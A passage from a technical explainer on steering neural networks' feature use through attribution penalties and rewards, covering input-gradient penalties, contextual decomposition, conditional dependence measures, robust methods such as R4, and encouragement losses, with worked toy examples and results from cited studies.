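| Drop in output when the feature is set to 0 | 1 | 1 |

A small change in x2 has no effect because x1 is the smaller input, so the gradients attribute everything to x1. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over every order in which the features could be added. Each input adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so both receive 0.5.

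Contextual decomposition gives 0 for both x1 and x2. For x1, β is 1 in the first ReLU. In the second ReLU, x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes −3, so β is again ReLU(1) = 1, and the two β values cancel in the output. For x2, β is 0 in both ReLUs. The whole output ends up in γ because neither input produces any output alone.

Each of these scores is a reasonable definition of relevance, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values somewhat subjective. But the choice of score affects steering. The contextual decomposition score of x1 is already zero at this input, so a penalty on it has nothing to reduce, even though setting x1 to 0 would remove the entire output. An expert who discourages a feature therefore also has to choose what counts as relying on it. Training can even lower a feature's attribution without changing how much the network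 relies on it, as a later section discusses.

### Features that no single pixel contains

The attributions above all score inputs or regions of the input. They cannot directly score a feature such as the asymmetry of a mole, because asymmetry depends on how the two halves compare, and no single input represents it. One solution is to find a direction in a hidden layer that represents the feature. Another is to measure whether the network's predictions vary with the feature.

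The second approach uses conditional dependence, the idea behind the earlier tests of skin-lesion classifiers. A feature X counts as used if it is statistically related to the prediction Ŷ among examples with the same true label Y. The calculation needs only the values of X, Ŷ and Y for each example in a batch. X can come from a patient's record, a doctor's rating or a program that measures asymmetry. X stays fixed during training, so gradient descent changes the measured dependence by changing the predictions.

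Colored MNIST shows why the comparison must be among examples with the same label. In its training data, a digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour 80% of the time. If a network uses only colour, its predictions still agree with the shape in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases, because shape and colour are both related to the label. Without conditioning on the label, the network would appear to use shape. Among images with the same label, however, shape and colour are unrelated, so the conditional test correctly shows that the network uses only colour.

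In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) assume that a signal S alone determines the label, and that data collection has linked a misleading feature B to S. They prove that a perfect classifier's predictions then depend on B overall, but not once the label is fixed. Penalizing unconditional dependence on B therefore pushes the network away from correct predictions, while penalizing dependence conditional on the label does not.

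They tested this on small images of crosses and squares. Every cross in the training set was green and every square violet, while colour and shape were unrelated in the test set. Ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy. Two ways of measuring dependence, explained below, gave these results as penalties:

| Measure | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% |
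| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% |

The proof does not cover features that really affect the label. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where pregnancy creates a real link between a person's sex and the outcome.

**Conditional mutual information** measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Ŷ when Y is already known:

I(X; Ŷ | Y) = Σ p(x, ŷ, y) · log [ p(y)·p(x, ŷ, y) / (p(x, y)·p(ŷ, y)) ]

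The sum runs over all combinations of values, and p is the probability of each combination. The result is zero exactly when X and Ŷ are independent given Y. With natural logarithms and two equally common labels, the result for the network that uses only colour is about 0.50 for colour and 0 for shape.

These probabilities are difficult to estimate from the small batches used in training. For continuous predictions, the score I can also become infinite if X and Y together determine Ŷ exactly. Blunk and colleagues therefore convert it to √(1 − e^(−2I)), which maps 0 to 0, 0.5 to about 0.8 and infinity to 1. Estimates of I can be slightly negative, even though its true value cannot. They leave negative estimates unchanged because replacing them with a constant would make the gradient zero.

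**Conditional HSIC**, short for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, avoids estimating probabilities. For a batch of m examples, it builds a table K for each variable that records how similar every pair of examples is. The ordinary version multiplies the tables for X and Ŷ:

HSIC = tr(KX·H·KŶ·H) / (m − 1)²

The matrix H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. The score is high when examples with similar values of X also tend to have similar predictions. The conditional version is tr(GX·S·GŶ·S), where G = H·K·H, S = (I + GY/m)⁻¹, and I here is the identity matrix. The matrix S reduces the similarities that come from sharing a label.

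Conditional dependence has two weaknesses. First, the score depends only on a feature's values, so in the example with two copies, x1 and x2 always receive the same score. This is true even with weights (1, 0), where the input gradients are 1 and 0 and replacing x2 with noise changes nothing. Conditional dependence therefore cannot be used to steer a network from one exact copy to another. Second, if the model predicts every label perfectly, its predictions cannot vary among examples with the same label, so every feature scores 0, even one that the model relies on completely.

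Penzel and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result shows only that information about the feature reaches the prediction, not that changing the feature would change the prediction.

### How feature use changes during training

Penzel and colleagues used conditional dependence to track which features networks use during training. As in the study of published skin-lesion classifiers, two of three tests had to agree, because no single test is reliable for every kind of continuous data. One of the tests computes conditional HSIC, then recomputes it after each of 1,000 shuffles of the feature values and predictions among examples with the same label. It counts the feature as used if the original score is higher than almost all the shuffled ones. A test took about 2 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for a training step. Tests like these are too slow to use in a loss term, and their yes-or-no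 results have no gradient, so steering uses the underlying scores instead.

The first experiment used artificial data with 100 input variables, of which only the first and last carried information about the label. At the start, the network used 26 variables. After about 13 passes through the data, it used three and was as accurate as a linear model, at 86.9%. Accuracy then stayed flat for around 20 passes while the boundary between the classes became sharper. When the boundary began to bend, accuracy rose again, and from the 45th pass on the network used only the two informative variables.

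In a second experiment, a network learned to tell handwritten threes from eights. The features were the image's distances from 20 average pictures, one for each digit and one for each of ten types of clothing. The network used most of these features early on and dropped more than half of them by the end, although the distance from the average three became important only later. After 70 passes, accuracy barely improved, but the set of features the network used kept changing. The network finally relied mainly on the distances from the average three, eight and, unexpectedly, six. According to one of the tests, the network used almost every feature throughout training, which Penzel and colleagues consider a failure of that test.

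The melanoma classifiers described earlier showed the opposite trend. The network pre-trained on everyday photographs already used about a quarter of the 12 features before it was trained on moles, while the randomly initialised one started with almost none. Both used about 60% after roughly 200 batches. Penzel and colleagues suggest that features such as dermoscopic structures are complex enough that a network first has to learn to detect them.

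These results support measuring relevance throughout training, since a network can change the features it uses while its accuracy stays the same. They also suggest that the best time to intervene depends on the feature. The pre-trained network responded to coloured patches from the start, so a penalty could act on them immediately. A term that encourages the network to use dermoscopic structures may have little effect until the network begins to detect them.

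## Penalties that lower the relevance of unwanted inputs

The oldest form of feature steering reduces a network's reliance on inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant. The developer adds the attributions of those inputs to the loss, so gradient descent favours weights that predict well without using the marked inputs.

### Penalising input gradients

The penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017 is the middle term of this loss:

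−Σn Σk ynk · log ŷnk + λ · Σn Σd (And · ∂/∂xnd Σk log ŷnk)² + μ · Σi θi²

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. As before, A_nd marks the irrelevant inputs and λ is the steering weight. The last term is weight decay, which penalises the squares of all the network's weights θ_i.

Ross and colleagues found that the penalty worked best on the logarithms of the probabilities. A network with two classes shows a likely reason. If p is the probability of one class and g is the gradient of its log-odds, the penalty on log probabilities applies to (1 − 2p)·g, while a penalty on plain probabilities would apply to p(1 − p)·g. At p = 0.99, the sizes of these are 0.98g and about 0.01g, so the penalty on plain probabilities would almost vanish wherever the network is confident.

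The usual method of choosing λ, trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, fails here because those data normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, a tenfold mismatch between the two made little difference, but a much larger λ made the network's predictions no better than guessing.

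Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares. The penalty also worked on the combined flower and tumour measurements from the previous section, where the penalised network was almost equally accurate with and without the flower measurements.

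A third data set, made up of tiny images in two classes, was used to test whether the penalty could switch a network from one rule to another. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced networks that used the corners. Penalising the corners made them use the top row instead, though over a wide range of λ they used both.

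A linear model shows how λ can produce such a mixture. Let x1 equal the label and x2 equal the label plus noise with variance 0.25. Ordinary training uses only x1. With a penalty of λ·w1², the best weights are in the ratio w1 : w2 = 0.25 : λ:

| λ | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

If x2 were an exact copy of x1, any positive λ would eventually eliminate the network's reliance on x1, because the network could switch to x2 without increasing its prediction loss. This kind of penalty therefore cannot keep a network partially reliant on a fully redundant feature.

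Getting the network to switch rules required annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some annotated images. Annotations also reduced the number of training examples needed. When every pixel except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty.

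### Finding several models without annotations

Experts do not always know in advance which inputs are misleading. For such cases, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models that rely on different inputs:

1. Train a model without a penalty.
2. In each training example, mark the inputs whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on all the inputs marked so far, and repeat.

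The series ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the models. On the tiny coloured images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than chance, because no other rule was left. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, though by the last round some predictions relied on the grey squares again. The procedure does not identify which models will work outside the training data.

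### Penalising groups of inputs

An input gradient measures the effect of one pixel at a time. Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), the method of Rieger and colleagues, instead penalises the contribution β of any chosen group of inputs S:

λ · Σn ΣS |β(xn,S) − target|

These penalties usually push the relevance of unwanted inputs towards zero. CDEP did better than gradient penalties on the coloured digits described earlier, where it penalised single pixels but not larger groups, leaving the network free to use shape. But on Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut occupies its own pixels, CDEP reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the input-gradient penalty and 60.1% for ordinary training.

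The target relevance can also be above zero. Rieger and colleagues made a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend rely more on race and its interactions with other features. The share of Black defendants who did not reoffend but whom the network classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39%, and the share for white defendants from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network lowered the figure for Black defendants only to 44%.

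Their most realistic test used 21,654 skin-lesion images, with coloured patches in about half of the benign ones. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand. The team then trained the last layers of a network pretrained on everyday photographs. In the results below, AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions the network detects with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct.

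| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, after deleting images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

CDEP performed best, but deleting the images with patches produced at least half of its gain on each measure. The comparison with the input-gradient version is also uneven, because memory limits restricted that version to small batches and little tuning. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network still used another shortcut, the rulers that appear in roughly 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones.

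Later tests did not reproduce CDEP's advantage. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) made a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. CDEP scored 14.5%, about the same as ordinary training (15.1%), while the input-gradient penalty scored 72.5%. On the skin-lesion images, CDEP (60.9%) and the input-gradient penalty (60.2%) had nearly the same worst-group accuracy. Heo and colleagues used a smaller network without pre-training and different metrics, which may explain the change.

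### Why a small gradient is not enough

As the earlier saturation example showed, a network can rely on an input even where its gradient is zero. This can happen at every training example at once. Suppose a shortcut x is always 0 or 1 in training and equals the label, and the network learns f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Since f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the network relies on the shortcut completely. But its gradient, 6x − 6x², is zero at both points, so the gradient penalty is zero too.

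Heo and colleagues found the same problem in a small network with two inputs, one of which it was supposed to ignore. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was parallel to the unwanted input's axis at every training point but curved in between. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a family of random functions called Gaussian processes, that a zero gradient at the training points guarantees little elsewhere unless the functions are very smooth. But weight decay makes the whole network smoother, so it can also suppress features the expert wants to keep.

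Their alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and require the prediction to remain correct:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over |ε| ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + m·ε), y)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, m is 1 for marked inputs and 0 for the others, ε is the change to each input, and κ is the largest change allowed. In the example above, a change of 1 turns x = 0 into x = 1, where the output is wrong by 1, so this loss detects the shortcut.

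Finding the worst possible change exactly is too slow for large networks, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random changes. Another, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps to search for a harmful change, but may miss the worst one. The third, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and calculates the resulting range at each layer. The final range is certain to contain every possible output.

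Randomly changing the unwanted inputs works poorly when many of them contain the same shortcut. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D exact copies of the label as unwanted inputs and one wanted input whose noise has variance 1/K. Training with random noise of variance 1 on the copies gives the wanted input a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, this is 0.5 for 10 copies but only about 0.02 for 392, the number of pixels in half an MNIST image. The noise on the copies averages out, so their mean remains a good predictor. A worst-case change would move all the copies in the same direction, so it would not average out, but in a deep network it becomes harder to find as the number of inputs grows.

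On the harder Decoy MNIST, projected gradient descent scored 67.6% and interval bounds 68.1%. Adding the input-gradient penalty to either raised accuracy to 96.9%. Measurements of the gradients suggest that the methods complement each other. The gradient penalty alone shrank the gradients of both the decoy and the digit, while interval bounds alone kept the digit's gradients much larger than the decoy's but didn't make the decoy's small. Combining them made the decoy's gradients small and kept the digit's much larger. The combination took 3.5 times as long as ordinary training when it used interval bounds and 7 times as long when it used projected gradient descent.

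The skin-lesion networks still depended on the patches after training with these methods. When Heo and colleagues covered the patches with their average colour, accuracy on those benign images fell from 99.6% to 82.5% for networks trained with interval bounds and the gradient penalty, and from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with projected gradient descent alone.

### Keeping the gradient small around each example

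Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a single penalty. Their method, called robustly right for the right reasons (R4), penalises the largest gradient anywhere near the training example:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖

The change ξ affects only the marked inputs, and ε limits its total size. In the example f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, the gradient is zero at x = 0 but 1.5 at x = 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the penalty is therefore 1.5, and training can reduce it.

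Ghitu and colleagues argue that this limits how much the marked inputs can affect the output. They claim that if the gradient never exceeds δ within the permitted range, the output changes by at most δ·ε·(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a small gradient implies small second derivatives, which is not always true. For instance, sin(kx)/k never has a gradient larger than 1, but its second derivative can be as large as k. The conclusion is still true, because the mean value theorem gives the tighter limit δ·ε. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 2, the output can change by at most 0.2. The guarantee covers only changes of up to ε to the marked inputs of the examples used.

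The three versions of R4 differ in how they estimate the maximum. Rand-R4 tries random changes and Adv-R4 searches with gradients, so both can underestimate it. Cert-R4 uses interval bounds, which never underestimate it. For example, the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) has a gradient of 0 at x = 0. If x can change by up to 1 in either direction, x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the gradient lies between 0 and 1 and the bound is 1. But the bounds can be much too large. The difference between two identical units always has a gradient of 0, but interval arithmetic bounds each unit's gradient separately and gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference.

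The formulas printed for the three versions measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, not the gradient's size. A linear model that relied heavily on a shortcut would score zero, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The formulas therefore match the stated objective only if training also penalises the gradient at the example.

The table below gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on four data sets. Decoy DERM adds coloured corner patches to skin-lesion images, while ISIC is a skin-lesion archive with real patches. In the plant images, which show leaves, the background is the shortcut.

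| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85 | 68 | 63 | 65 |
| Interval bounds with gradient penalty | 88 | 70 | 71 | 76 |
| Rand-R4 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 66 |
| Adv-R4 | 90 | 70 | 67 | 79 |
| Cert-R4 | 95 | 78 | 72 | 82 |

Cert-R4 clearly leads on Decoy MNIST, where its results varied little between runs. The ranking on real images is less certain because the results varied more, with a standard deviation of 9 points for Cert-R4 on ISIC and 29 points for Rand-R4 on the plant images.

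Ghitu and colleagues also tested the language model BERT on film reviews, adding one word to every positive training review and another to every negative one. Words cannot change by small amounts, so Adv-R4 replaced these words with other misleading words. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 65% with the gradient penalty and 83% with Adv-R4. They report no Cert-R4 results for this test or for a larger image network. Even on small networks, the accuracy of Cert-R4 dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers from the one it was tuned for.

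### How much the annotations contribute

Ghitu and colleagues tested whether the older penalties needed their annotations. They removed a growing share of the masks, which mark irrelevant inputs, while keeping weight decay fixed. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods hardly changed, but it fell when the researchers moved weight decay away from its tuned value. Much of the older methods' apparent success may therefore have come from smoothing the whole network. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay on this data set, and its accuracy collapsed only when it had no masks.

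The gradients on ISIC support the same conclusion. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the gradients could vary within the permitted range. For ordinary training, the figure was 0.42 for marked inputs and 0.45 for the rest. The gradient penalty reduced both to about 0.002, so it had weakened the useful features along with the patches. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 lowered the figure to 0.9 for marked inputs and left it at 39 for the rest. This measure favours Cert-R4, which directly minimises this kind of bound, but the large gap between marked and unmarked inputs shows that the penalty was selective.

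R4 worked well on the artificial data even when only 20% of the examples had masks. The accuracy of the masks mattered more than how many there were. Masks that were too large did the most harm because they extended the penalty to useful pixels, while masks that were too small had little effect.

Even accurate masks do not guarantee better predictions. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* that training with masks helped when the test data differed from the training data. But the gains did not closely follow how far attributions had moved towards the features experts marked. In a comparison by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, penalties and targets for attributions raised accuracy on shifted test data by at most 1.6 percentage points on average.

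### When the unwanted feature is not an input

All these penalties require the unwanted feature to correspond to particular inputs. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) describes a case where it does not. Automatic markers of spoken English can give higher scores to longer answers, which lets learners raise their marks by talking more. A network that receives a recording or transcript has no separate input for length, so there is no length gradient to penalise, and a mask cannot isolate length.

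Gao and colleagues therefore penalise the network's scores instead:

−ρ(ŷ, y) + λ · ρ(ŷ, z)

Here ŷ is the network's score, y is the human score, z is the number of words, and ρ is a differentiable version of rank correlation. The penalty needs only a word count for each answer.

Longer answers tend to be better, and word count correlates at 0.66 with the human scores in Gao and colleagues' test data. They therefore offer two settings for λ. A moderate value reduces the network's reliance on length to the human level. A higher value reduces it further to deter cheating, but also lowers accuracy somewhat.

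## One loss that both discourages and encourages features

The penalties in the previous section tell a network which features to avoid, but not which ones to use instead. Blunk and colleagues therefore add a reward. Their loss is:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ · (Σi∈D ‖ci‖ − Σi∈E ‖ci‖)

L is the ordinary prediction loss of a network with weights θ, D is the set of discouraged features, and E is the set of encouraged ones. The relevance of feature i, written ci, comes from the current batch of examples. The bars stand for size, measured with either the L1 or the L2 norm, which gave very similar results in the paper. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls when an encouraged feature becomes more relevant.

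The loss has no target strength for any feature, and it uses a single λ for both discouraging and encouraging features. If λ is very small, the steering instructions have almost no effect on training, and if it is very large, the labels have almost none, so the developer has to find a value in between.

Blunk and colleagues measure relevance with contextual decomposition or conditional dependence, both described earlier. A contextual decomposition score has no upper limit because it is part of the network's output. For conditional dependence, they convert conditional mutual information to a score that cannot exceed 1.

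### Nine inputs that carry six variables

The main experiment uses artificial data with built-in redundancy. The label is a weighted sum of six independent random variables, with weights drawn between 0 and 1. The network receives only nine inputs, each a different random mixture of these variables. The team checked that six of the nine inputs are enough to reconstruct all the variables, so a network can ignore the first three inputs and still predict perfectly.

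They made nine such data sets with 1,400 training examples each, and trained a small network with one hidden layer for 90 passes through the data. Each run either discouraged or encouraged the first three inputs, with values of λ from 0.001 to a billion. The table gives the mean squared error on test data for some of these values:

| λ | Discouraging, contextual decomposition | Discouraging, mutual information | Encouraging, contextual decomposition | Encouraging, mutual information |
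|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 45.5 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 9.4 million | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 52 million | 0.413 |
| 10,000 | 0.657 | 0.911 | 55 million | 1.753 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 58 million | 1.873 |

For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 would have an average error of about 2, because the square of each of the six weights averages one third.

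Discouragement barely increased the error up to λ = 1. The larger errors at higher λ were avoidable, since the other six inputs contain everything the network needs. They probably occurred because the steering term became so large that gradient descent hardly responded to the labels.

Encouragement with contextual decomposition failed at every positive λ in the table. Even at λ = 0.01, the average error was more than 20 times that of a network that always outputs 0, although errors varied widely between data sets. The errors level off at around 50 million, probably because the step sizes of the optimiser, AdamW, barely depend on the size of the gradient. Once the steering term dominates, a larger λ therefore changes little.

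Encouraging features with mutual information was much safer. It reduced performance by 0.005 at λ = 1 and by 0.413 at λ = 100, but at the highest values of λ the network was barely better than one that always outputs 0.

Blunk and colleagues conclude that steering generally succeeded in changing the features' influence but is very sensitive to λ. No single value can work everywhere, partly because the right λ depends on the units of the labels. Multiplying all the labels by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but leaves the mutual information unchanged, so λ would have to be 100 times larger to keep the same balance.

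### Why encouragement is harder

The example with two copies of the same information shows why discouragement and encouragement behave so differently. Discouraging x1 adds a penalty on its weight w1 to the squared error:

(1 − w1 − w2)² + λ·w1²

The model can then switch to x2 without making worse predictions. For any positive λ, the minimum is at w1 = 0 and w2 = 1.

Encouraging x2 subtracts a reward instead:

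(1 − w1 − w2)² − λ·|w2|

This loss has no minimum. The weights w1 = −99 and w2 = 100 fit the data perfectly and give a reward of 100λ, while w1 = −999 and w2 = 1,000 give ten times as much. A smaller λ slows the growth of the weights but does not stop it.

Redundancy removes the limit. If x2 were the only input, the loss would be (1 − w2)² − λ·|w2|, with a minimum at w2 = 1 + λ/2. At λ = 0.01, the weight would be only half a per cent too large. With a second copy of the input, the model can cancel any excess. A linear model on the nine-input data can do the same, because the last six inputs can exactly cancel the effect of any weights on the first three. Encouragement is therefore least stable on redundant data, where developers most need it to choose between features.

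The predictions could stay perfect while the weights grow, but gradient descent adjusts w1 only in response to an error, so w1 lags behind w2. If the reward is w2² instead of |w2|, its slope grows with w2, and the lag and the error grow too. Networks with hidden layers have a similar problem, because an input's contribution is a product of several weights. This probably explains the enormous errors in the table.

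The influence score, which is measured by replacing a feature with noise, can make this failure look like success. At w1 = −99 and w2 = 100, replacing x2 with noise gives an error of 2 × 100² = 20,000, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. The influence of x2 has risen 40,000-fold, but that of x1 has risen 39,204-fold, so the model relies on x2 only slightly more than on x1. A high score for an encouraged feature is meaningful only when compared with the other features' scores.

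The score also ignores whether a feature pushes the prediction in the right direction. The weights (1, 0) predict perfectly, while (−1, 0) always give the opposite of the right answer and have an error of 4. In both cases, replacing x1 with noise changes the error by 2, so x1 has the same influence. Developers therefore need to check the ordinary error as well, as Blunk and colleagues do.

### Why rewarding conditional dependence can reward mistakes

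With conditional mutual information, the reward cannot grow without limit because each feature's score is at most 1. For three encouraged inputs, the total is at most 3λ. At the minimum of the combined loss, the prediction loss on the training data is therefore at most 3λ above its lowest possible value.

This measure has a different problem, which Blunk and colleagues do not discuss but which follows from its definition. Write the prediction as Ŷ = Y + e, where Y is the label and e is the error. The measure compares only examples with the same label, among which only the error can vary, so the score of a feature Xi comes from the errors alone:

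I(Xi; Ŷ | Y) = I(Xi; e | Y)

This is why every feature scores 0 when the predictions are perfect. From there, training can increase the score only by introducing errors that depend on the encouraged feature. Without steering, training on the nine-input data ends with almost perfect predictions, so the rising errors in the last column of the table are expected.

In theory, those errors could be tiny. Suppose the prediction is Y + 0.001·X1. Then X1 and Y together determine the prediction exactly, so the converted score is 1, its maximum. Yet the squared error is at most a millionth, and the network may rely on X1 no more than before. In practice, training has to estimate the score from a batch in which few examples have nearly the same label. This estimate would probably miss very small errors, so the network would have to make larger ones to gain the reward.

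For a penalty, the same property is an advantage, because it leaves a perfect classifier alone, as in the proof by Reimers and colleagues.

### Discouraging colour in images

Blunk and colleagues tested their loss on images only to discourage a feature, using Colored MNIST, the red and green digits described earlier. Discouraging colour with conditional HSIC raised accuracy on the shifted test from 0.58 to 0.70. Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, a network that uses shape perfectly would reach 0.75, so steering closed about 70% of the gap between 0.58 and 0.75.

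The result for conditional mutual information is unclear. The printed sentence reports "such a clear increase" with this measure too, but the next paragraph contrasts the measure with HSIC, so the word "not" is probably missing.

The paper also calculates that knowing the shape never changes the best guess on the training data. For a red digit of five or above, the colour favours one label by 4 to 1 and the shape favours the other by 3 to 1, so the label favoured by colour is still more likely, at 57%. The best possible accuracy without memorising examples is therefore 80%. The unsteered network exceeded this on its training images, so it had memorised some of them. Steering appeared to stop the memorising with both measures.

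Blunk and colleagues infer that learning shape helps a network during training only if steering discourages colour. This is true for accuracy but not for the usual classification loss, which also depends on confidence. A red digit has the label its colour indicates with a probability of 92% if its shape agrees and 57% if its shape disagrees, so a network that also uses shape can reach a lower loss. The unsteered network's accuracy of 0.58 on the shifted test suggests that it had already learned something about shape, because colour alone gives 0.50.

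They did not try encouraging shape on these images. The problem with perfect predictions would not arise, because with the wrong labels even the best classifier makes errors. A network that always follows the shape would have a converted mutual information score of about 0.82 for shape, the highest possible on this data. Rewarding shape could therefore work better here than rewarding inputs did in the regression experiment.

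### Setting a target instead of an open-ended reward

One remedy for unlimited growth is to reward relevance only up to a target t. In the example with two copies, the loss becomes:

(1 − w1 − w2)² + λ·(w2 − t)²

For any positive λ, the minimum is at w2 = t and w1 = 1 − t, and the predictions are perfect. A target of t = 0.75 gives w1 = 0.25 and w2 = 0.75. Targets can therefore make the model rely partly on an exact copy, which a penalty that pushes relevance towards zero cannot do.

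Choosing the target attribution is difficult. Integrated gradients make this easier, because the attributions of all the inputs add up to the change in the output. If the output is a probability, a target of 1 means one input should account for a rise from 0 to 1.

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) used such targets to train a network that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They added the squared distance between each chosen word's attribution and its target to the loss. In one experiment, they gave words for social groups a target of 0 to discourage reliance on them. The predicted probability that "I am gay" is toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while accuracy on ordinary test comments changed only from 95.5% to 95.8%. However, the network also relies less on these words when someone uses them as insults.

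In a separate experiment, Liu and Avci encouraged a list of toxic words with a target of 1. The average attribution of the word "moron" changed as follows:

| Share of training data used | Ordinary training | With encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.002 | 0.044 |
| 5% | 0.002 | 0.462 |
| 10% | 0.077 | 0.290 |

The attributions rose but stayed well below the target. Encouragement clearly improved accuracy when the network had only 1% or 5% of the data. The benefit faded with more data, as the ordinary network learned to use the toxic words without encouragement. With the smallest training sets, a rule that flags every comment containing a listed word did better than either network.

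This method also required tuning λ. Liu and Avci tried values from 1 to 100,000,000 and settled on 1,000,000 for discouragement and 100,000 for encouragement.

### Rewarding a share of the total

Another remedy is to reward a feature's share of the total relevance. For the two copies, this share could be |w2| / (|w1| + |w2|). It is 1 for the weights (0, 1) but only about 0.5 for (−99, 100), so the model gains nothing from large weights that cancel out. This reward also encourages one feature and discourages the others, because the share can grow when the model relies more on the encouraged feature or less on the rest.

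Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, apply this idea to objects in photographs. An annotator draws a box around the object, and training maximises this share:

share = positive attribution inside the box / positive attribution in the whole image

The Energy loss is the negative of this share. It does not specify how the network should distribute relevance within the box, so the network can concentrate on the object and ignore any background in the box. But the loss counts only positive attributions, so it does not discourage the network from using the background as evidence against a class.

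The team compared the Energy loss with one loss that only rewards relevance inside the box and another that only penalises relevance outside it. On two collections of everyday photographs, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between prediction quality and the share of attribution inside the box. This is partly expected, since only the Energy loss directly optimised that share. The loss that only rewarded relevance had little visible effect on the attributions.

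A test on bird photographs is more informative because it does not depend on attributions. Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Either the bird or the background is enough to predict the label, so the labels give no information about which one the network should use. With boxes for only 1% of the training images, they steered some networks towards the bird and others towards the background, then tested them on waterbirds photographed on land.

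Without steering, the networks followed the bird in 43.4% of these images and the background in the other 56.6%. Steering towards the bird raised the bird's share to 56.1%, and steering towards the background raised the background's share to 62.8%. The same loss moved the predictions in either direction, which is good evidence that encouragement can work on images. The effect was only partial, however, since networks steered towards the bird still followed the background in 44% of the images.

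### Using both directions at once

Blunk and colleagues designed their loss to both discourage and encourage features, but always left either D or E empty. The example with two copies suggests that using both could sometimes solve the problem of unlimited growth. If training discourages x1 and encourages x2, the steering term is λ·(|w1| − |w2|), which equals −λ for both the weights (0, 1) and the weights (−99, 100). The penalty on x1 cancels the extra reward for x2, so growing the two weights together does not lower the steering term.

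The cancellation depends on how the loss measures the size of the weights. If it squares them, the steering term is λ·(w1² − w2²), which is −λ for (0, 1) but −199λ for (−99, 100), so the weights would still grow without limit. The cancellation also requires training to discourage the feature that offsets the encouraged one. If other features can offset it without a penalty, the weights can again grow without limit.

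Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned vision transformers, which are image classifiers that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They computed a relevance between 0 and 1 for each part of the image. One loss term pushes the background's relevance towards 0, and another pushes the object's relevance towards 1. A third term raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, to keep the steering from reducing its accuracy.

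They gave the discouraging term a weight of 2 and the encouraging term only 0.3, because relying too much on the background was the more common problem. A target of 1 for the whole object could also keep the network from concentrating on the object's most useful parts.

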